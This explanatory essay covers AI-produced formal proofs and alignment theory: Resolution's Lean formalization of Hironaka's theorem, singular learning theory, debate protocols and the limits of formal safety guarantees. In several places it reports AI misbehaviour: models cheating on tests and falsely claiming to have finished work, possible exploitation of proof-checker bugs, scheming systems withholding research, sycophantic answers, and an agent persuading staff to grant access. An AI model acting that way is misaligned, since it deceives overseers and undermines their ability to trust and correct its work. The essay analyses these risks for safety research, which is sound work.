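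Definitions may be the hard part. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes a theorem of his that took only a few pages to prove once he had the right concepts. The difficulty was sensing that something like it should be true and finding language that made it easy to state. He thinks he was a much better mathematician when he wrote those definitions than when he used one of them to settle a well-known conjecture, although settling the conjecture made his reputation. The definition of charge played a similar role in the four color proof, on a smaller scale.

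This kind of invention is not a separate task among the seven, and nearly all of the eight cases concern problems that somebody had already stated. The cases are therefore poor evidence for or against a machine's ability to build a theory. Better evidence would be a set of concepts that a model introduced without being asked and that mathematicians then adopted because it made their own work easier.

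Even then, people might continue doing mathematics. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) describes a possible future in which mathematics splits in two, with machines proving important theorems for use elsewhere and people doing mathematics for pleasure and company, as they still play chess. People would choose their own problems, but their choices would no longer direct the research that others depend on. In Litt's bleaker scenario, papers keep appearing but hardly anyone reads them, and mathematics stalls even though the machines are better at it than any person.

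## Alignment theory written as machine-checked mathematics

Alignment researchers usually want a theorem as a tool, while mathematicians may value one for its own sake. Resolution, a nonprofit launched in 2026 under the name Sequent, pursues several theoretical and experimental approaches to aligning superintelligent AI, and admits that all of them could fail. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million in base funding and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs.

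In October 2026 Resolution reported that its AI agents had formalized the resolution of singularities, a theorem in geometry that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. Geoffrey Irving, the organization's chief scientist, writes in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that the organization's new name refers partly to this theorem. A theory of how neural networks learn depends on the theorem, which is not itself about AI.

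### Making a sharp point smooth

The curve y² = x³ has a sharp point at (0, 0), where its upper and lower halves meet. Mathematicians call such a point singular. To remove this singularity, we replace y with a new variable t = y/x, the slope of the line from (0, 0) to the point (x, y). Putting y = tx into the equation gives t²x² = x³, and dividing by x² leaves x = t², a parabola, which is smooth everywhere. Each value of t gives a point (t², t³) on the original curve. For example, t = 2 gives (4, 8).

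One substitution isn't always enough. Starting from y² = x⁵, the same step gives t² = x³, which is the first curve again, so it takes a second substitution to finish. With more variables it is much harder to see which substitutions to make, or whether the process ever ends. Hironaka proved that a finite sequence of such steps always works, for any number of equations and variables, and leaves the points that were already smooth unchanged.

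In *Resolution of Singularities*, Kollár demonstrates a standard technique on the surface x² + y³ = z⁶. He looks at the slice where x = 0, the curve y³ = z⁶, and uses this simpler problem to determine the substitutions for the whole surface.

Hironaka's theorem covers the real and complex numbers. The slicing technique can fail in number systems based on remainders after division by a prime, and mathematicians have worked on those cases for decades. On December 6, 2026, Bhatt and Kollár released a Lean proof for such systems, which they had received from someone who wants to remain anonymous (*Resolutions*, 2026). The proof has about 4.5 million lines and took several days to compile. Learning theory doesn't need this stronger result, because the weights of a neural network are real numbers.

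### What singular points have to do with learning

A network's loss measures how badly it does its task, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and the correct output is always 0. The loss is proportional to (ab)², so it is zero whenever either weight is zero. On a graph of the two weights, the settings with zero loss form two lines that cross at a singular point.

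By contrast, a loss of a² + b² is zero only when both weights are. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, these are the shares of all settings that come close to perfect:

| Loss at most | Share for (ab)² | Share for a² + b² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 5.6% | 0.008% |
| 0.000001 | 0.8% | 0.00008% |

As ε shrinks, the share of parameter settings with loss below ε shrinks roughly like ε^λ, apart from a slowly changing factor. The exponent λ, called the learning coefficient, is 1 for a² + b² and ½ for (ab)². In *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform*, Vaintrob discusses a larger version in which a and b are matrices, and writes that a volume of this kind entirely controls how a Bayesian learner behaves.

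A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every setting of the weights and raises the probability of those that fit the data. Regions with many good settings therefore end up with more of the total probability. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which LessWrong's *Singular Learning Theory* describes as applying algebraic geometry to statistical learning. Under his assumptions, the learner's average excess error on new examples is about λ/n after n examples, when n is large. After 1,000 examples that is 0.0005 for the first loss and 0.001 for the second, although both have two weights. The shape of the loss near its minimum thus affects how well the learner generalizes to examples it hasn't seen.

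λ was easy to find for (ab)² because that loss is a product of powers. Other losses need a change of variables first. Suppose the loss is (y² − x³)², where x and y are now weights, so the perfect settings form the curve with the sharp point. Near that point, for positive x, we can put x = u² and y = u³v, which turns the loss into u¹²(v² − 1)². A small area du dv in the new variables corresponds to an area of 2u⁴ du dv in the old ones.

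Each factor of the loss limits the learning coefficient λ to at most (a + 1)/b, where a is the factor's power in the area and b is its power in the loss. The factor u gives (4 + 1)/12 = 5/12. The factors v − 1 and v + 1 don't appear in the area, so each gives (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2. The learning coefficient is the smallest of these bounds, 5/12, whereas a smooth curve of perfect settings would give 1/2.

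Hironaka's theorem guarantees that suitable variables exist for a very wide class of losses, even when nobody can write those variables down. Without the theorem, Watanabe's method would work only for losses that somebody had already simplified.

This theory considers all possible weights, but real networks usually learn by gradient descent, which follows one path through them. Watanabe's formula also describes the limit as n grows indefinitely, and it assumes a smoother loss than many networks have. Researchers can rarely calculate λ for a network, so they estimate it by sampling nearby weights. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* describes an attempt to do this for a small network that adds remainders, using an estimate that has been proven to approach λ only in idealized systems.

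### A week in September

According to Resolution's account of the formalization, quoted in *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026), a researcher first worked with agents on a general outline for people to read and a 112-page plan that divided the proof into very small steps and closely followed published proofs. The researcher then put an orchestrating agent in charge, which launched other agents to work out mathematics in prose, write Lean code and check that the project was staying on track.

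The agents worked from September 4 to 10 and finished with an audit on September 11, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026). The researcher intervened about 30 times, or roughly four times a day. The code was then substantially reorganized.

| Quantity | Resolution's figure |
| --- | --- |
| Text read by the models | About 100 billion tokens, 90% of it reused from a cache |
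| Text written by the models | About 300 million tokens |
| Estimated cost of the tokens | $135,000 |
| Lean code | About 600,000 lines |

This comes to about 22 cents per line, excluding the researcher's time and the later reorganization. The speed was not exceptional for that month. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, reports working with collaborators to formalize a major theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations in roughly 48 hours and 414,000 lines.

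Of the seven tasks, the people at Resolution clearly kept the choice of problem, and they chose this theorem because their research needed it. The researcher and the agents that helped write the plans chose the route together, though the key ideas came from Hironaka and later mathematicians. Agents did nearly all the detailed work, and Lean checked it. The researcher and agents jointly wrote the readable plan, which also explains the argument. Neither Clark nor EconoTimes describes the 30 interventions, so they could have been anything from mathematical corrections to restarting a stuck agent. Neither source reports who compared the formal statements with the theorem Resolution wanted. That comparison matters more than usual for a library, because a wrong definition would affect everything people later build on it.

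Resolution has already used the library to extend parts of singular learning theory. Its longer-term aim is "patterning", its term for using an understanding of how models learn to shape what they learn. EconoTimes points out that Resolution didn't report any test showing that a model had become safer. So far, the formalization has given alignment researchers a better mathematical tool at a price a research group can afford.

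### Checking one step of a long argument

Irving had put a theorem about debate into Lean three years earlier, when he was at Google DeepMind. Debate is a method of AI oversight that he and two colleagues proposed in 2018, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) consider a task such as drafting a long legal contract. People could in principle check every sentence carefully, but that would take too much of their time. Instead, one AI system defends the contract, the other looks for a mistake, and people judge only the disputed point.

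People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the debaters argue about probabilities. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, calls the debaters Alice and Bob and the judge Vera. They go through the argument one judgment at a time:

1. Alice gives the probability that a person would answer yes to the next question.
2. If Bob accepts it, the protocol picks yes or no at random with that probability and moves on.
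3. If Bob objects, Vera puts the question to people enough times to decide who is right, and the debate ends.

If Bob never objects, the last answer is the result. An argument with a million steps therefore needs human judgments about only one of them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest player wins with probability clearly above one half, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The honest player needs to do only somewhat more work than carrying out the full argument would take, and the number of human judgments doesn't depend on the argument's length.

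The theorem assumes that small errors in the judgments don't change the final result too much. More precisely, there is a number K such that changing the probability of each judgment by at most ε changes the probability of the final result by at most Kε. If the argument picks one of 100 judgments at random and uses its answer, K is 1.

The assumption is much less favorable if all 100 judgments have to be yes. If the probability of each yes falls from 100 to 99 percent, the probability that all are yes falls from 100 percent to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. A change of one percentage point lowers the result by 63 points, so K is at least 63. Vera has to notice errors of about 1/K, which takes on the order of K² judgments. Checking a long chain of reasoning in which every link must hold therefore takes many judgments, and such chains are common in practice.

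The theorem also treats human judgment as the standard of truth. If most people would get a question wrong, or if Alice could mislead them by how she words it, the protocol would accept the wrong answer. The theorem assumes that the debaters know how people would answer each question, but a real model can only predict this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, which is that the models must be able to write out their reasoning in a form that people could judge with enough effort. After training, no person takes part, and Alice's answer stands unless Bob objects.

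*How to Avoid Debate*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, criticizes the assumptions that the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful. It replaces the debate with proofs from a single model. The original theorem allows a dishonest player to be stronger, but the honest one must be able to follow the whole argument, and the theorem does not make either model honest.

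The Lean version covers less than the paper. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, it proves the protocol correct and counts the questions each player asks, but leaves out other computation and memory use. Irving called the theorem "fairly simple" and the paper "just a baby step". He wrote the Lean proofs himself, and Eric Wieser reviewed the code. People did everything in this project except check the formal steps, much as in the early Lean projects.

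### When neither debater can find the mistake

Some arguments are too long for even the honest debater to work through. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 1,000 smaller claims, one of which is wrong, and neither player can tell which. Bob may know the conclusion is false but be unable to point to the mistake. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows that natural extensions of the protocol to such arguments have this problem.

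*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a different game, in which Bob estimates how likely each claim is to be true instead of having to find the false one. The result depends on a stability assumption, roughly that small changes in these estimates don't overturn the conclusion. An argument that fails if any one of 1,000 claims fails is a difficult case for this assumption too.

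In May 2025 Irving formalized another result he wanted for later work on AI safety. *Outcome indistinguishability* (Irving, 2025) describes the theorem, which is about predictions that pass a chosen set of tests. For a rain forecast, one test might count rainy Mondays. The forecast passes if the average count is nearly the same for predicted weather as for real weather. According to the theorem, a fairly small program can pass every test in the set to within an error ε. The limit on the program's size grows like 1/ε², so the limit is a hundred times larger when the error is ten times smaller.

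This theorem needs few assumptions about the world, but its guarantee covers only the chosen tests. A forecast could pass the Monday test and be badly wrong about Tuesdays. Similarly, an AI system could pass every chosen test and still behave dangerously in a way that none of them measures. Irving also formalized only the claim that a small program exists, and left out how much data it would take to find one.

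Hironaka's theorem, the 2023 debate theorem and this one all had human proofs before anyone wrote them in Lean. Alignment theory also has open problems precise enough to give to an AI system. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reports that its "Matching Sampling Principle" has led to many concrete technical problems. The principle is roughly that one should be able to estimate a network's average behavior from its internal structure as accurately as by running it on random inputs, using the same amount of computation. Giving these problems to AI systems would test whether they can supply new ideas in alignment theory, which Resolution's agents did not have to do.

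## Whether the same division of labor could work for alignment theory

ARC's problems are precise enough to give to an AI system, but most questions about alignment aren't yet. One proposal for tackling them copies the way mathematicians now work. People would write the definitions, describe the ways an AI system could cause harm (the threat models), and decide which questions matter most. Machines would search for proofs, and a kernel would check each one, so nobody would have to trust the machine that found it.

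People have started on their share of the work. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how a model can do well on its training task but act unsafely in a new setting, for instance because the inputs have changed or someone has written a malicious prompt. AISI hopes that mathematics can provide early signs of such failures, proofs that certain guarantees are impossible, and new algorithms.

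### False proofs and missing ones

Lean's proof-checking kernel is the most dependable part of the plan. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which AI systems wrote convincing but false proofs, oversold unfinished work or cheated on tests. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29 percent of its answers. In a Lean project, the kernel would reject such work.

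In 2026, some people began to worry that an AI agent might look for a bug in Lean's kernel instead of writing the proof it was asked for. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless told to. Lean's developers have nevertheless encouraged people to write more checkers, and there are now 36.

A kernel offers no protection against an AI system that holds back. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith warns in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that a scheming system, one that secretly pursues its own goals, might withhold good research it could have done. If such a system reports that it found no proof, the statement may be false or too hard to prove, or the system may have held back. In each case, there is no proof for the kernel to check.

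### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge the results:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number-go-up | Did a precise measure improve? | Predicting text more accurately; lowering the rate at which a model cheats |
| Normal science | Do the predictions fit the experiments? Is the mathematics correct? | Physics, biology and mathematics; experiments on whether a model fakes good behavior |
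| Conceptual research | People think about it and argue | Philosophy and forecasts of the far future; threat models and formal definitions of agency |

Carlsmith classifies research by how people can test its ideas, regardless of how much thought they took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but he doesn't count it as conceptual research because people could test it with experiments and calculations.

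He puts mathematics under normal science because people have long been fairly good at telling whether a proof is correct, even without a proof assistant. He is more worried about conceptual research, where people have a poor record of settling disagreements. The proposal leaves this conceptual work to people. A paper that defines agency may contain theorems that a kernel can check, but it can't check whether the definition captures what people mean by an agent. The essay *Agent foundations* describes a similar difficulty. A scientific theory has to match observations and a theorem has to follow from its axioms, but theoretical work on agents doesn't quite fit either description.

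Some readers objected that the three kinds are a distraction, because all that matters is how easy a result is to verify. One answer is that the two views are close, because experiments and formal methods are among the main things that make a result easy to verify. But a single scale of verifiability is more useful for dividing up the work, since one paper can have parts at both ends. For example, a proof assistant's kernel may need only minutes to check a theorem about agents, while people argue for years about the definition the theorem uses.

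The same readers pointed out that a researcher may be able to verify one answer to a question but not the opposite answer. Suppose a researcher asks an AI system whether a theory leaves out anything important. If the system names something, the researcher can usually check whether it is right. If the system replies that the theory looks complete, the researcher has nothing specific to check, and a system that tends to tell users what they want to hear will often give that answer.

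Carlsmith expects that building a safe superintelligence will take a lot of conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that people won't need major conceptual advances to reach an earlier goal, an AI system that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts. Experiments could then show which ways of supervising AI systems work. For example, physicists who don't know string theory could use AI systems to try to reproduce recent results in that field that the systems had never seen. If they succeeded, their way of supervising the systems would have helped them judge work outside their expertise. Such a test would be harder to run in philosophy, which has fewer agreed answers to compare with.

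It is an open question whether machines could also take over writing the definitions. In a discussion under *What kind of alignment research do you hope to speed up anyway?*, one participant expected AI systems to become extremely good at proving theorems, and perhaps at stating conjectures formally, but was much more pessimistic about their finding good formal representations of ideas. Another replied that proving new theorems also involves inventing concepts. The results of 2026 bear out the prediction about proofs, but they only modestly support the reply, because Claude's new inequality for the zeta bound was about objects mathematicians had already defined.

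### A theorem about safe systems

Suppose an AI system proves in Lean that any system with some property P is safe. The formal statement might be:

```
theorem safe_of_P (S : System) (h : P S) : Safe S
```

The kernel checks that `Safe` follows from `P`, but not that the two definitions match what people intend or that any particular neural network has property `P`.

To see how much is left to do, imagine a tiny network that reads a sensor value x between 0 and 1 and sets the dose of a drug to

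3 · max(0, x) + 3 · max(0, 1 − x)

units. Let P mean that the dose never exceeds 4 units for any x from 0 to 1, and suppose someone has proved that 4 units can't harm a patient, at least in a mathematical model of the body.

This network has P, because the two terms always add up to 3. But a program that works with intervals, like those in the Kepler proof, treats the terms separately. Each is at most 3, so it calculates that the dose is at most 6, which is too high a limit to prove P. If it cuts the range of x into quarters, it gets a limit of 3.75 in every quarter, which proves P.

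Cutting up the range becomes impractical when there are many inputs. If each input's range is cut into quarters, ten inputs give about a million pieces to check, and 100 inputs give more than 10⁶⁰. Cleverer methods need fewer pieces, but a language model has billions of adjustable numbers and accepts almost any text. Running the network on a large sample of inputs takes much less computation, but it leaves gaps between the test points, as some of AlphaEvolve's evaluators did.

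The patient can still be in danger even if the network is proved to have P. If the sensor breaks and sends a 2, the formula gives 6 units. The theorem remains true because it applies only to values from 0 to 1. The patient might also get two doses within an hour, which the definition of P doesn't cover.

The definitions are much harder to write for alignment than for a drug pump. Suppose P means that a model never states anything it has recorded as false. If nine patients in a drug trial recovered and the treatment killed the tenth, a model with this property could still tell a doctor only that nine out of ten patients recovered. To rule out that answer, the definition would have to cover what the doctor is likely to conclude from it.

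A definition can also be useless in other ways. If P is so strict that no system has it, the theorem is true but never applies. If `Safe` only means doing no harm, a program that refuses every request is safe. An AI system that may choose P can make it almost the same as `Safe`, so that the theorem is easy to prove and all the difficulty lies in showing that some network has P. AlphaProof Nexus often failed in a similar way, by putting the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma.

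The Riemann hypothesis avoids most of these problems:

| What has to be true | Riemann hypothesis | "Any system with P is safe" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The conclusion follows | Several kernels accepted the proof | A kernel could check a proof |
| The statement means what people intend | Experts had agreed on it before there was a proof | People have no agreed definition of "safe" |
| The theorem applies to the thing people care about | It is about the zeta function itself | Somebody has to show that a real system has P |

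The Lean community could vouch for the formal statement within a day because specialists had already vetted it. The last row of the table is just as important. A network running in a hospital or a bank can behave differently from the network described in a theorem, whereas the zeta function is a mathematical object and can't differ from the function in the theorem once its definition is right.

### For and against formal guarantees

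Even so, proofs have an advantage over tests because they cover every input in their statements, including those an attacker would pick, and not only the inputs somebody tried. This is especially valuable when failures are too dangerous to learn from. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out that nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence, watch the catastrophe and then adjust the system. A kernel can check a proof and give a clear answer without putting anyone in danger.

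Proofs used to be too slow and expensive for most software because few people could write them. This is much less of an obstacle now that agents can write a library like Resolution's for about $135,000 in tokens. The best candidates for proof are the ordinary programs around a model, such as the code that controls which files an AI agent may open, because programmers can specify exactly what such code should do. Lean's verified checkers show that an AI system can write both a useful program and a proof about it.

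Skeptics reply that a mismatch between a program and its specification, the formal description of what it should do, is usually less dangerous than a mismatch between the specification and the world. Even if the code that guards the files is perfect, an AI agent could persuade an employee to grant it access. A proof may even do harm if it makes people less careful about what it leaves out. And as the drug trial shows, people often can't state formally what they care about. Companies might also prefer a product without a proof if the one with a proof is slower or more limited.

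The Riemann proof has weakened another traditional objection, that nobody should believe something important on the basis of a huge file of code that nobody can read. Experts had good reasons to accept that result within two days, but they could all read and understand the short statement at the top of the file. If the definition of "safe" took 10,000 lines, as one proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture did, most people relying on the theorem would have to trust somebody else's reading of the definition.

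Formal guarantees therefore seem most promising for the software around a model, and for limited claims about small networks. Proofs that a safety method can't work are also attractive, because a faulty definition does less damage there. It might lead people to abandon a method that would have worked, whereas a faulty definition in a guarantee might lead them to rely on a method that doesn't.

### Tasks that people judge badly

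The proposal also assumes that people are good at the work it leaves to them. Bowkis and three AISI colleagues, including Geoffrey Irving, who formalized the debate theorem, give reasons to doubt this. They discuss a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps gather evidence about whether the next is scheming, and people or agents then combine the evidence into one overall probability. They set aside possible sabotage by the agents and argue that even well-meaning agents could produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong.

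In the paper's terms, a task is "crisp" if it is clear what counts as success, as with proving a theorem, and "fuzzy" if experts can reasonably disagree about the answer. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as whether a picture contains a bus. The paper is about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, and it lists three that are important for alignment.

One difficulty is measuring what you care about. Nobody can safely put a powerful AI system in a position to do serious harm to see what it does, so researchers use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or small models trained to misbehave. They must then decide what the results mean for the real system, which is much like deciding whether P is the right property.

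Another problem is combining evidence that isn't independent. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new AI system isn't scheming, and each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and there is a 10 percent chance that the theory is false in a way that makes all ten conclusions wrong, that chance is at least one in ten. Proof-checking kernels don't solve this problem. If ten theorems use the same faulty definition of honesty, none of them is about honesty, even if many checkers accept the proofs.

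The last is steering a body of research, which means deciding which directions are worth pursuing and whether the work as a whole leaves important gaps. Bowkis and colleagues mention it only in a footnote, but it is the closest of the three to strategic direction in mathematics. They give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory forced physicists to abandon the idea. They recovered from the mistake because they could keep testing their ideas. With alignment, an overconfident assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone notices the error.

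The recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed how badly people judge what research will achieve. About a month before the proof, Terence Tao suggested that the hypothesis might be proved in 2050. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that expert forecasters had given a 10 percent chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Claude did no better, putting the chance of success within a 40-day window at 0.05 percent and calling anything above 0.5 percent "badly miscalibrated". Alpöge tried anyway, and if he had failed, he would have lost only time and computing. Mathematicians can therefore choose research directions badly without serious harm, but people responsible for a powerful AI system can't.

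It may also be hard to tell newcomers what to work on. A commenter under *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* doubts that it is feasible to point people at the parts of the alignment problem that matter. If the commenter is right, mathematicians recruited to the field and given strong AI systems could prove many theorems about less important questions.

None of this supports handing the judgment to machines. Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in AI-written research to be harder to find than human ones. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, some of which may look nothing like human errors.

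One of the suggested remedies resembles what happened to the Riemann proof. An AI system would periodically turn a large body of research into a few new papers that people could check, and a second system would test whether it could predict the original conclusions from those papers alone. Having fewer papers would make it easier to see which results share an assumption, but people would still have to judge whether that assumption was true.

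### What AI safety researchers made of the Riemann proof

Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Snider (2026) argued in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* that AI systems had become superhuman at research before they could act on their own in the wider world. He considers this order lucky because AI companies were training their models for both. He also points out that Claude kept working on the problem instead of talking Alpöge into an easier one, and that there was no sign it had broken into anyone's computers to look for a solution. Snider suggests that an AI system that can work through 175,000 Lean files might do the same for the billions of features inside a neural network.

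A mathematician and an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis in about six weeks. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom had imagined a much worse outcome, in which an AI system asked to prove the hypothesis turns the whole solar system into computing hardware to do so.

In a reply to Snider, a commenter called Random Developer questions whether automated alignment research has anything to find. The commenter suspects that the only alignment possible is a weak kind that will fail the first time a superintelligence has a strong reason to break it. A superhuman researcher might then report that the problem has no solution. Even if a solution exists, it could be far harder to find than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The commenter admits to having no argument for this intuition. Another reader asks what "broad real-world autonomy" means and how research differs from it, apart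 from not involving robots.

Claude's good behavior on the Riemann proof is encouraging, but the proof was an undemanding test. Alpöge wanted something a kernel would accept, so Claude had little to gain from cutting corners. Its behavior there is weak evidence of what it would do on a conceptual question, where bad work could pass as good. Interpreting a neural network's features also differs from writing Lean, because no kernel can confirm that an interpretation is right. Snider is more confident that the pessimists overreacted than he is in the rest of his argument.

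Eliezer Yudkowsky drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes in full, he writes that the methods behind the proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", and that this unfortunately includes making better AI. He compares the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent. Nobody can make a standard weapon from it yet, but the same process might soon yield material pure enough for one.

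In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) agrees that what happens to mathematics is "small potatoes" by comparison. He thinks AI systems may be able to start a spiral of self-improvement within months, because AI research requires much the same abilities as mathematics. Some people had suggested that the Riemann hypothesis was simply easier than everyone thought. Nate Soares, another researcher who warns of extinction from AI, replied that much more efficient AI algorithms might then also be easier to find than expected.

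Williams is less sure that the ability will carry over. AI systems might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. That would make some dangers less worrying, but it wouldn't help alignment much. Building more capable models is closer to mathematics than to planning a wedding, because researchers can measure whether a new model is better. If AI is strongest where people can test the results, it could speed up capabilities research long before it helps anyone decide what "safe" should mean.
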